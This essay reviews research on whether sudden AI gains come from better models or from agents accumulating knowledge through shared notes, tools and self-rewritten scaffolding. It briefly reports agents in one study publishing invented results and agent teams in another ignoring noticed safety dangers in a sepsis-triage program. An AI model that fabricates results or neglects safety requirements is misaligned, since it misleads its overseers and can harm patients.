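Whether a jump benefits one group or everyone depends on how easily others can copy it. In an early debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson made this point by comparing genes with culture. Improvements to human brains couldn't spread to chimpanzees because the two species largely couldn't exchange genes, so humans kept the advantage. Within human societies, people can imitate an invention or learn about it from others, which limits the inventor's lead. Hanson therefore asked what would stop one AI system's discoveries from spreading to the rest. Yudkowsky replied that even if AI systems shared improvements to their own design, a human brain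 couldn't use them. Sharing might therefore stop one AI system from dominating the others but still leave people behind.

Hanson nevertheless accepts that human ancestors crossed a threshold. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he attributes this to modest improvements in watching others, imitating them and controlling the hands and voice. He sees no sign of a major change in the brain's design. He doesn't expect one AI system to leap far ahead, because progress in most fields comes mainly from many small innovations. He says he would reconsider if someone found innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or an important design difference between human brains and those of other primates.

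The source of a gain also affects how easily it spreads. A company can keep its model's weights secret, but the notes and tools that help its agents are often plain text or code. Rivals who see them can copy them and may be able to use them with a different model. The benefits of a public knowledge store should therefore spread widely. A private store could widen its owner's lead with every problem the owner's agents solve, since rivals would have to work out the solutions themselves.

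### How to tell the explanations apart

The cultural explanation leads to different views of AI, depending on whether AI has already gained most of the benefit of culture or still has to cross an accumulation threshold.

A sudden gain without new weights wouldn't by itself show that AI agents had crossed such a threshold. Giving a model a calculator can raise its arithmetic scores immediately, but the scores soon level off. If agents are accumulating knowledge, their performance should keep improving as they add to a shared store. They should also do better than the same number of agents that use the same amount of computation but can't see one another's work.

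A better model might be the only one able to write notes worth reading. Introducing it would then start the accumulation of useful notes, and the resulting gain in capability could look like support for the raw-cognition account. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the new model's notes to the old model and by testing the new model without notes.

| | Raw-cognition account | AI has already absorbed culture | AI has an accumulation threshold ahead |
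|---|---|---|---|
| **What would cause a sudden gain** | A larger or better-designed model passes a threshold in reasoning | Nothing like the human jump, though AI research by AI systems or rapid collection of new data could speed up progress | Agents become able to keep, check and build on one another's results |
| **How broad it would be** | Many unrelated abilities improve at once | Mostly limited to areas with new data | Starts in areas with quick, reliable tests and widens as the store grows |
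| **Whether it needs new weights** | Yes | Usually, because models absorb most new knowledge through training | No, although agents may first need a good enough model |
| **What would count against the view** | Large, broad gains while the weights stay fixed | A sudden, broad gain without a matching increase in data or computation | Agents with a good shared store soon stop improving, or do no better than separate agents with the same computation |

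## Experiments in which AI systems learn from one another

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games. People have played Go for at least 2,500 years, and their knowledge of it is a good example of cumulative culture, since no player could work out all the standard openings alone. AlphaGo Zero began with the rules and random moves, and improved by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on games between strong human players. That network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

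An individual learner can therefore surpass a long tradition without access to it, at least in Go. But Go suits this kind of learning unusually well. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, so a program can play many games quickly, and every game ends with a clear winner. A person who plays five games a day for 50 years plays about 91,000 games. The program played more than 50 times as many in three days. A cook preparing cassava can't make millions of meals or see at once whether a change made the food safer.

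If ten successive agents do better than one, they may simply have practised ten times as much. Strong evidence of cumulative culture requires later agents to surpass what one agent reaches alone with the same total practice, computation or spending.

### Generations of game-playing agents

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran experiments on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Each new generation started from random weights and could watch the best agent of the previous generation. The chance of seeing that agent fell steadily to zero during training, so every new agent eventually had to act without it. As a control, they trained a single agent for as long as several generations combined.

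On all three tasks, agents that learned from earlier generations outperformed an agent that trained alone. In the first, agents had to learn a hidden sequence of digits by guessing, and a single round of learning from predecessors was enough to beat an agent that had trained alone for as long as five generations. In the second, they had to visit several goals in a hidden order, and later generations again did better than the lone agent. In the third, they had to find a short route between cities whose positions they couldn't fully see. They overtook the lone agent after two generations but improved less afterwards. Cook and colleagues got similar results when the agents' weights stayed fixed and each agent learned only by updating its short-term memory.

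Part of the advantage came from starting afresh. The lone agent settled too early on habits from its first experiences, and resetting part of its network helped it. Agents that had both resets and predecessors to watch did best, so learning from others helped beyond the effect of resetting. The comparison may still favour the generations somewhat. Cook and colleagues count only one agent per generation in the budget, but each generation could contain several, and the experimenters chose the best one for the next generation to watch.

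In the digit task, agents accumulated less if they first trained alongside a demonstrator that made hardly any mistakes. They came to rely on copying and explored too little. A demonstrator that made too many mistakes was also bad, because it taught the agents little about learning from others.

### Extra computation disguised as teamwork

Experiments with language models often don't control for effort. Five agents that debate for two rounds make about ten calls to a model, while one agent that answers immediately makes one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies for this problem. In 123 comparisons a group beat a single quick answer, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared once the single model could answer several times. Groups scored about four percentage points lower on average than single models with several samples or a matched budget.

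In one of the audited studies, by Choi and colleagues (2025), a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, five agents debating reached 71.5 percent, and a majority vote of the five agents' first answers, before any debate, reached 74.7 percent. Debate used more computation than voting and gave a worse result. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents matched or beat groups on questions that require several linked steps, when both were allowed the same amount of thinking. They expect groups to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long text, or when the group gets more computation.

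These results are less damaging to the cultural hypothesis than they may seem, because agents that have the same weights and read the same question have no new evidence to offer one another. People in a village can teach one another because they have had different experiences. Still, having different information isn't enough. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for a four-option question among agents built on a small public model, the agents' debates led to the right answer less often than random guessing would have.

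### Does a model that argues with itself learn socially?

A single model may also be able to debate with itself. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. On 8,262 problems, the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B contained far more questions and answers, changes of viewpoint and reconciliations than that of comparable models not trained to reason this way, even after the researchers controlled for length.

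To test whether this conversational style causes better answers, the researchers identified a pattern of activity inside a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 that usually accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. Strengthening the pattern raised the model's success on an arithmetic puzzle from 27.1 to 54.8 percent. Suppressing it lowered success only to 23.8 percent, so the model's normal performance doesn't seem to have depended on it much. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its results and abandon bad approaches more often, so the benefit could come from checking, whether or not the checking takes the form of a conversation.

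In a second test, small models first learned from worked solutions written as either dialogues or monologues, with the same problems and correct answers in both. They then trained on the puzzle with rewards for correct answers. Early in this training, one model reached about 38 percent accuracy after learning from dialogues and 28 percent after monologues. Later in training, another model reached 40 percent after dialogues and 18 percent after monologues. But a version of the first model that had not been trained on dialogues eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained version, and it developed conversational habits on its own.

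Evans and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study, say that the conversational structure causally accounts for reasoning models' advantage on hard tasks. This claim goes beyond the evidence because the direct causal tests used small models and mostly one kind of puzzle. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the workings represent a group or one mind imagining a group.

A model that argues with itself is not a social learner in the sense that matters for the cultural intelligence hypothesis. All the voices in the argument have the same weights and the same information, so nothing passes from one individual to another. The model may have learned how to argue from people's writing, which would be social learning, but it uses that skill without interacting with anyone else.

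### Sharing papers and tools

Agents can learn more from one another when each has done different work. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) gave teams of agents, which they call laboratories, an online archive for their research papers. Each laboratory planned experiments, wrote code and reported the results, trying to find better ways of instructing a small language model to solve 500 mathematics problems. A laboratory that could read its earlier papers raised the model's accuracy from 70.2 to 78.2 percent over 40 papers. When a laboratory could not read them, accuracy improved little after the first ten papers and levelled off at about 73.8 percent.

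This comparison is mainly evidence for the value of keeping records, since the laboratory without access couldn't consult even its own earlier work. A better test of social learning compares three laboratories that shared papers with three that worked separately. The connected laboratories averaged 78.7 percent and the separate ones 77.4. That difference is six or seven problems out of 500, which is small for so few runs. The best of the connected laboratories reached 79.8 percent. Together, the three spent about $280, compared with $92 for the single laboratory that reached 78.2 percent.

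The best method from the single laboratory had the model produce several lines of reasoning and combine them, so some of its gain probably came from extra computation on each question. The method also improved scores on three other tests, in science, medicine and general knowledge. Some of the agents' papers reported invented results, and Schmidgall and Moor had to check the code and output by hand before they accepted a score.

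Sharing made a bigger difference in *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), which studied coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolding. In one condition, each new agent learned only from its own line of ancestors, while in the other, agents worked in pairs and pooled their records of what they had tried. Both conditions produced a similar number of agents at a similar cost, about $13,000 for the main test. On a set of real software repairs, the best agent from the sharing condition solved 71.0 percent, compared with 56.7 percent for the best agent from the isolated lines. On a second set of programming tasks, the figures were 88.3 percent with sharing and 68.3 percent without.

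The records show that sharing helped by bringing improvements from different lines together in one agent. Weng and colleagues identified nine important improvements to the agents' tools. The best sharing agent had eight of them and the best isolated agent had five. The four that the best isolated agent lacked had appeared in other isolated lines but never reached it. The sharing agents improved most in the middle and later stages, and the run ended before any clear limit appeared. Both conditions switched to a stronger model two-thirds of the way through, so the late rise doesn't show that the benefit of sharing grows over time, but the switch can't explain the gap between the conditions.

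### Passing on notes

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, made a stricter comparison between a chain of agents and a single agent that kept its whole history. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the player has to work out that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. The single agent played each world eight times. In the chain, eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The layout changed each time, so only knowledge of the rules was useful.

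The table gives average scores out of five. For the chain and the single agent, it covers the last four of the eight attempts.

| Model | No information | Chain passing notes | One agent with its full history | Told the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 |
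| gpt-6-luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 |

Agents with notes did much better than agents with no information, so knowledge built up. But every chain did worse than the single agent. For four of the six models, the eighth agent in the chain was about as good as the single agent on its fourth attempt, and for the other two the chain was further behind. The chains' scores were still rising at the end. The single agent had the same number of attempts as each chain but used more computation, because it had much more text to read.

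Most of the loss arose because each writer had seen only one attempt and the previous note, so rules that take several attempts to notice never made it into the notes. When Liu let each writer read the full record of earlier attempts, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss for the two strongest models, on the worlds where the loss was largest. Telling writers to record their evidence or keep a list of open questions made little difference. The length of the notes wasn't the main problem, because Liu could state all the rules of any world in 300 characters. The change of agent wasn't either, because a new agent that received the full record did about as well as the agent that had made the attempts, and slightly better with gpt-6-astra.

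The notes also show how accumulation can stall. With gpt-6.1-sol, a correct fact survived into the next note 89 percent of the time, while a missing fact appeared in the next note 14 percent of the time. At those rates, a chain would lose facts as fast as it gained them once its notes held about 56 percent of the rules. The actual notes levelled off at about 50 percent. A survival rate of 95 percent would raise the predicted level to about 74 percent, and doubling the rate at which missing facts appeared would have nearly the same effect.

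People may do better at this. In a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, chains of people who left messages about unfamiliar video games learned roughly as fast as individuals who kept playing. But the layout of the games didn't change between players, so a message could simply describe a route that worked.

### Skill libraries and invented languages

A skill library stores reusable instructions or code. *SkillClaw* (2026) describes one shared by many users. The system collects records of what their agents did, turns them into improved skills and sends these to every agent, so one user's agent can benefit from another's mistakes. *SkillSmith* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to about ten percentage points over an earlier method on two question-answering tests. But the earlier method also used a library, so the comparison doesn't show how much an agent gains from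 having a shared library at all.

These libraries can become too large. *SkillVine* (2026) cites work by Song and Wei in which expanding a library to 202 skills reduced performance by up to 21 percent. Much of the drop came from agents choosing the wrong skill. A library can also stop gaining new kinds of skill. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), the library settled into a few recurring families of skills, and most later rounds only refined them.

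Some experiments let agents develop customs. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented languages and passed some of them to new agents that couldn't have constructed them alone. This resembles the result with the Zambian chimpanzees that learned to work a peanut machine, except that the agents also made the original invention. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents in a simulated world built on one another's creations only when scarcity, limited abilities and a lasting record of earlier work were all present. Under other conditions, their societies collapsed or stopped developing.

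Agents' behavior can change over generations for reasons other than learning. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game about giving over ten generations. After each generation, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o. As *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out, the models might have drifted in these directions without selection, and the experiment had no condition to rule that out.

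### Many agents with the same idea

Henrich's worry about populations of very similar AI systems has some support. In *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents worked separately to improve the training of a small language model. Within their first two experiments, five of the six found the same improvement, and the group spent about a third of its budget on duplicate work. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) reports that even a single research system often writes nearly the same program again and again.

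A shared record should prevent this, but agents have to update it and read it in time. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that shared notes but still both built the same two features within 13 minutes. For the first feature, neither had recorded its work when the other began. For the second, one agent had announced its plan, but the other didn't check the notes again before starting.

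Small differences between agents can help a group coordinate. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread their requests between options to complete up to eight jobs. Groups built on one model completed 6.0 jobs on average. Giving every agent the same number in its instructions lowered the average to 5.1, while giving each a different number raised it to 7.3. A second model also did best with different numbers, but a third made the same choice whatever its instructions contained. The numbers gave the agents no knowledge about the task. Different numbers probably helped by making the agents less likely to choose the same option.

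### Models trained on model output

The loss of variety can become permanent if new models train on text that older models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on human text, used its output to train the next model, and repeated this for several generations. Rare kinds of content disappeared first, and eventually the models produced repetitive nonsense. Each model slightly under-represented whatever was uncommon in its training data, and training the next model on its output compounded the error.

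The damage was much smaller when each generation also trained on a tenth of the original human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models stayed stable if developers added generated text to the human data instead of replacing that data. Liu's notes also lost much less when each writer could go back to the original record.

AlphaGo Zero trained entirely on its own games and kept getting better. The rules of Go determined who won each game, and those results corrected the program's mistakes, whereas nothing in Shumailov's experiment separated good text from bad. Generated data should therefore be safest where a computer can reject wrong answers before the next model learns from them.

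### Groups that do worse than one agent

Two studies from late 2026 found that groups can also fail when they already have the knowledge they need. Neither tested whether knowledge builds up over generations, but any population of agents that accumulates knowledge will have to act on it.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases and also a cost goal, but no program could meet both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by a team of one manager and eight coders than for programs written by a single agent. For two older models, the gaps were one and five points. However, stronger models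 didn't always have larger gaps, and on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest.

Missing more cases also kept costs down, so the teams weren't necessarily worse at programming. But agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, and when they noticed a danger, they more often ignored it or treated it as someone else's job. Reviewing one another's work and talking in a group chat didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them.

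Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different person but had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared these teams with a single agent that served everyone. In the budget task, teams based on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, and the single agent achieved 64 percent. Teams that couldn't communicate achieved 7 percent. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

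In the clinic, agents could read and write shared notes about patients. For four of the five models, teams without private messages did at least as well as teams that had them, so shared notes were often enough. The teams' main problem was that agents were reluctant to act. Many offered an urgent patient a later date or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine appointment. Adding a few sentences of instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. The single agent had reached 84.3 percent without those instructions, so much of its original lead over the teams came from how the agents handled each case.

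## Gains from tools and scaffolding when the model stays fixed

Paliskara and colleagues' clinic teams improved a great deal with a few extra sentences of instructions and the weights unchanged. Researchers can find out how much of an AI system's ability comes from what surrounds the model by changing the scaffolding while keeping the weights fixed, and how much comes from the model by doing the reverse. Changing only the scaffolding is a bit like comparing Franklin's sailors with the Netsilik, since the two groups had similar brains but different tools and knowledge.

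### Compute-equivalent gain

Raw scores are a poor way to compare techniques, because ten extra points on a mathematics test may be harder to get than ten on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common measure called the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training computation to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computation *C* reaches a certain score with a technique, and a model without the technique would need *C′* to reach that score, the gain is *C′*/*C*.

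One example is LATS, a scaffold that makes a model try several solutions, test them, reflect on its failures and build on the most promising attempts. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. By common estimates, training took about 2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for GPT-3.5 and ten times as many for GPT-4, so the compute-equivalent gain is more than 10. But LATS considers five options at each of up to eight steps and calls the model twice for each option, so it uses about 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 times as much computation to answer a question.

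Most of the techniques in the 2023 survey gave gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The estimates ranged from no gain, for a translation tool that didn't improve a model's translations, to more than 3,900-fold, for training a model to follow instructions. A very large estimate can just mean that extra training computation hardly helps on that test. Many of the techniques involved *fine-tuning*, a short period of further training that changes the model's weights, so they weren't purely scaffolding.

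The gains were also usually narrow, such as better arithmetic from a calculator, whereas more training improves almost everything. Some techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step, worked well only with large models, much as social learning needs fairly capable individuals.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Later comparisons give different estimates of how much scaffolding matters. One of the largest effects comes from CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, compares the team's scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

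| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 42 |

Opus 4.5's score nearly doubled less than two weeks after the team published the lower figure. Measured ability rose suddenly with no change to the weights, because the old software had prevented the model from doing tasks it already had the potential to do. This is a small example of an overhang. The team then corrected grading errors, which raised the score again, from 78 to 95 percent, without any gain in ability.

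The choice of scaffold also changed which model ranked first. Opus 4.1 came first with CORE-Agent and last with Claude Code. That may be unusual, since *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that models mostly rank the same across scaffolds on CORE-Bench, with a reliability of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. On a web-browsing test, reliability was 0.15.

Broader studies find that the model matters much more than the scaffold. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Average success rates ranged from 18.8 to 62.5 percent across models, but only from 42.9 to 45.2 percent across scaffolds. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, each in two scaffolds, on 54 benchmarks and found that the range between models was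 about five times the range between scaffolds.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix, falls in between. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching only the scaffold changes the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that changing the model inside a simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, raised the success rate from 52.8 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8 percent with Opus 4.5.

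The next table compares these results in percentage points. The ShellBench figures are medians, and the others are the largest gaps. The CORE-Bench figure for scaffolds includes a third scaffold, with which Opus 4.5 scored 33 percent, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

| Test | Same model, different scaffolds | Same scaffold, different models |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | 44 (Opus 4.5) | 36 (Claude Code) |
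| SWE-bench Verified | 11 (GPT-5), 15 (Kimi K2 Thinking) | 24 (mini-SWE-agent) |
| ShellBench | 6 | 46 |
| Shi and colleagues' 54 benchmarks | 9 | 45 |

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, found no clear effect of scaffolding on a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete about half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both commercial products, with METR's own, more general scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat a very simple loop in 50.7 percent of samples for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5 percent of samples for GPT-5.

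Scaffolding often affects a model's efficiency more than its success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that success rates differed by at most eight points between scaffolds, while the amount of text a model processed per solved task differed by up to fortyfold. *BankerToolBench* (2026) likewise reports a modest effect on the quality of investment-banking work and a large effect on the time it took.

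These studies probably understate what scaffolding contributes, because they mostly compare one good scaffold with another. All five scaffolds in ShellBench let the model read files and take actions, so the comparison doesn't show how models would perform without those abilities. The share of variation in scores that comes from the model also depends on which models a study includes. In ShellBench, differences between models accounted for 95.7 percent of the variation and differences between scaffolds for 0.36 percent. Among the five best models, the figures were 65.6 and 16.5 percent.

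### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

People wrote most of these scaffolds, so a model that uses one is benefiting from human engineers' knowledge. A system that writes its own scaffolding provides a better test of whether AI can build up knowledge while its weights stay fixed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built such a system. It started with one programming agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, and it repeated the following loop 80 times:

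1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The chosen agent reads the records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes an improvement to itself.
3. It writes the improvement into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

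On SWE-bench Verified, where the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, success rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had learned, for example, to view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Part of the gain came from the extra computation used by these repeated attempts.

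Two control experiments suggest that the improvements built on one another. When the original agent did all the rewriting, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, one bad rewrite made later improvements harder.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in both scaffolds. It scored 19.0 percent in the original and 59.5 percent in the final one. Changing only the model therefore didn't improve the score, changing only the scaffold added 30 points, and changing both added almost 40.

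The starting point was very low, though. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* gives a score of 49.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a human-designed scaffold. The loop mostly matched what human engineers could already do, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their best agent still fell short of the leading proprietary systems.

Several successors have changed how the loop chooses or makes its improvements. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by looking at whole families of related agents, so an agent with a mediocre score can be worth developing if its descendants do well. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent compare its attempts at several tasks, and compare its own attempt at a task with one by an agent from another line of descent. They ran their system and the Huxley-Gödel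 Machine from the same starting agent, with the same small Qwen model and 24 rewrites each. The table gives the percentage of tasks each system solved.

| Test | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel | Mendel-Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Polyglot (60 tasks) | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |

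Liu and colleagues tested the scaffolds developed on Polyglot, unchanged, on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. The Mendel-Gödel scaffold improved both scores, so at least some of its improvements were not specific to Polyglot. When the system could not learn from other lines of descent, it reached only 74.6 percent on Polyglot. Weng and colleagues found a similar benefit from shared knowledge in their group-evolving agents. But the five-point lead on SWE-bench Verified amounts to three of 60 tasks, and Liu and colleagues say that cost limited how many independent runs they could report.

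Some of these gains may come from fixing a poor match between a model and its scaffold. Liu and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a stronger model than their Qwen, but in the starting scaffold it solved only 45.0 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, while Qwen solved 68.3 percent. In the improved scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 75.0 percent.

### Where improvement stops

The Darwin and Mendel experiments ended after a fixed number of rounds, so they don't show how far this kind of improvement can go. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) found a limit by using games of different difficulty. A DeepSeek model with fixed weights played text-based games and rewrote its own scaffold between rounds. It could reason at length while rewriting but not while playing, so it had to turn its reasoning into instructions and code that it could use while playing. Its progress rose by 15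 to 39 points in four sets of moderately difficult games but didn't rise in NetHack, a notoriously hard dungeon game.

Zhou attributes this to two limits. The system needs feedback that distinguishes better scaffolds from worse ones, and the model must already be able to play the game reasonably well. Both were lacking in NetHack, so it's unclear from this result which mattered more. Zhou also cites work by Wang and colleagues in which automatically improved scaffolds sometimes did no better than giving the original agent more computation, and worked poorly on new tasks.

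*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that, in general, better scaffolding can approach but not exceed a ceiling set by the model's fixed weights. It acknowledges that its data don't prove the model causes progress to level off, because gains from rewriting might level off anyway, as they do over successive drafts of an essay. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can rewrite the procedure that improves them, which the Darwin Gödel Machine kept partly fixed. This removes one possible obstacle to further progress, but the weights still don't change.

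If there is such a ceiling, a better scaffold could still produce a sudden gain, but the next gain might require a better model. Human culture may have a similar limit, set by what people can learn, but it has kept growing for a very long time without obviously reaching it. The self-improving agents have also shown gains mostly in programming and games, where a computer can score every attempt. They do not yet show the broad gains with fixed weights that would be the strongest evidence against the raw-cognition account.

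### When a better model outgrows its scaffold

A model that can keep track of a whole plan doesn't need software to prompt it at each step. *CORE-Bench is solved* suggests that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered Opus 4.5. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* collects software repair results in which GPT-4o scored from 23.2 to 38.8 percent depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2 to 77.6 percent. Epoch AI also reports that scaffolds have a bigger effect on weaker models.

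But stronger models don't always depend less on scaffolding. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that they would, then tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was largest, at 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the test. On the easier questions, its gap was three points.

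The 28-point figure leaves out attempts affected by a software fault, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14. The scaffold that did worst on the harder questions also had different web tools from the other two, so its lack of a separate planning stage may not explain the whole gap. Still, the contrast between easy and hard questions makes sense, because a better model doesn't need help on tasks it already does well, but people then give it harder tasks, where new kinds of help may be useful.

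This complicates the comparison between scaffolding and culture. Some scaffolding software makes up for a model's poor memory or planning. When a new model makes that software unnecessary, the model itself has taken over the work, as we would expect on the raw-cognition account. A more capable model would still need other parts of a scaffold, much as a cleverer hunter still needs a kayak. These parts supply information that a model cannot get by thinking, such as the contents of a file or the result of running a program.

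### When training absorbs the scaffold

Developers increasingly train models to use tools, which makes it harder to separate a model from the tools and scaffolding around it. An early example in Davidson and colleagues' survey is Toolformer, a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The fine-tuning changed the model's weights and took about 0.1 percent of the computation used in its original training. Toolformer needed both the new weights and the tools to do better on mathematics and factual questions than GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train.

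Models may now be suited to particular scaffolds. *AgencyBench* (2026) compared scaffolds on only ten scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 20.5 percent higher with Anthropic's software for building agents than with a general scaffold. Two models from other companies also improved with Anthropic's software, by 10.6 and 8.6 percent, and *AgencyBench* suggests that those models' developers may have trained them to fit it. Similarly, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent in Claude Code.

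The ShellBench results are more mixed. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol passed 53.2 percent of attempts in Anthropic's Claude Code and between 62.6 and 64.7 percent in the other four scaffolds, as one would expect if the model were poorly suited to Anthropic's product. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best in Hermes, a scaffold Anthropic didn't make.

Some systems now improve the scaffold and the weights in turn. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that rewrites an agent's scaffold until it stops improving, then trains the model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* points to an earlier system, SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data. Updating the weights lets such a system improve beyond the limits of a fixed model, but SEAL got worse at earlier tasks as the updates accumulated.

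A child learning long division follows written steps at first and later does without them, but the method still comes from culture. Likewise, if developers train a model on records of agents using tools well, knowledge that began outside the model ends up in its weights. A gain that requires new weights is therefore weaker evidence for the raw-cognition account than it appears. A gain from new scaffolding can be just as misleading, because the model may need earlier training to use the scaffolding. Developers could separate the effects of training and scaffolding by training two versions of a model, one with practice using tools and one without, and testing each with and without the tools.

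## The record of AI progress up to late 2026

Companies rarely run controlled comparisons of that kind on the products they sell. A new model usually comes with new tools, new training methods and more computation at the same time. The public record can show when AI abilities rose faster than expected, but the evidence about causes is mostly that certain changes happened around the same time as the gains.

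### Five points in two months

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a single number. According to Globaia, which charts it, Epoch AI fixes the index's arbitrary scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

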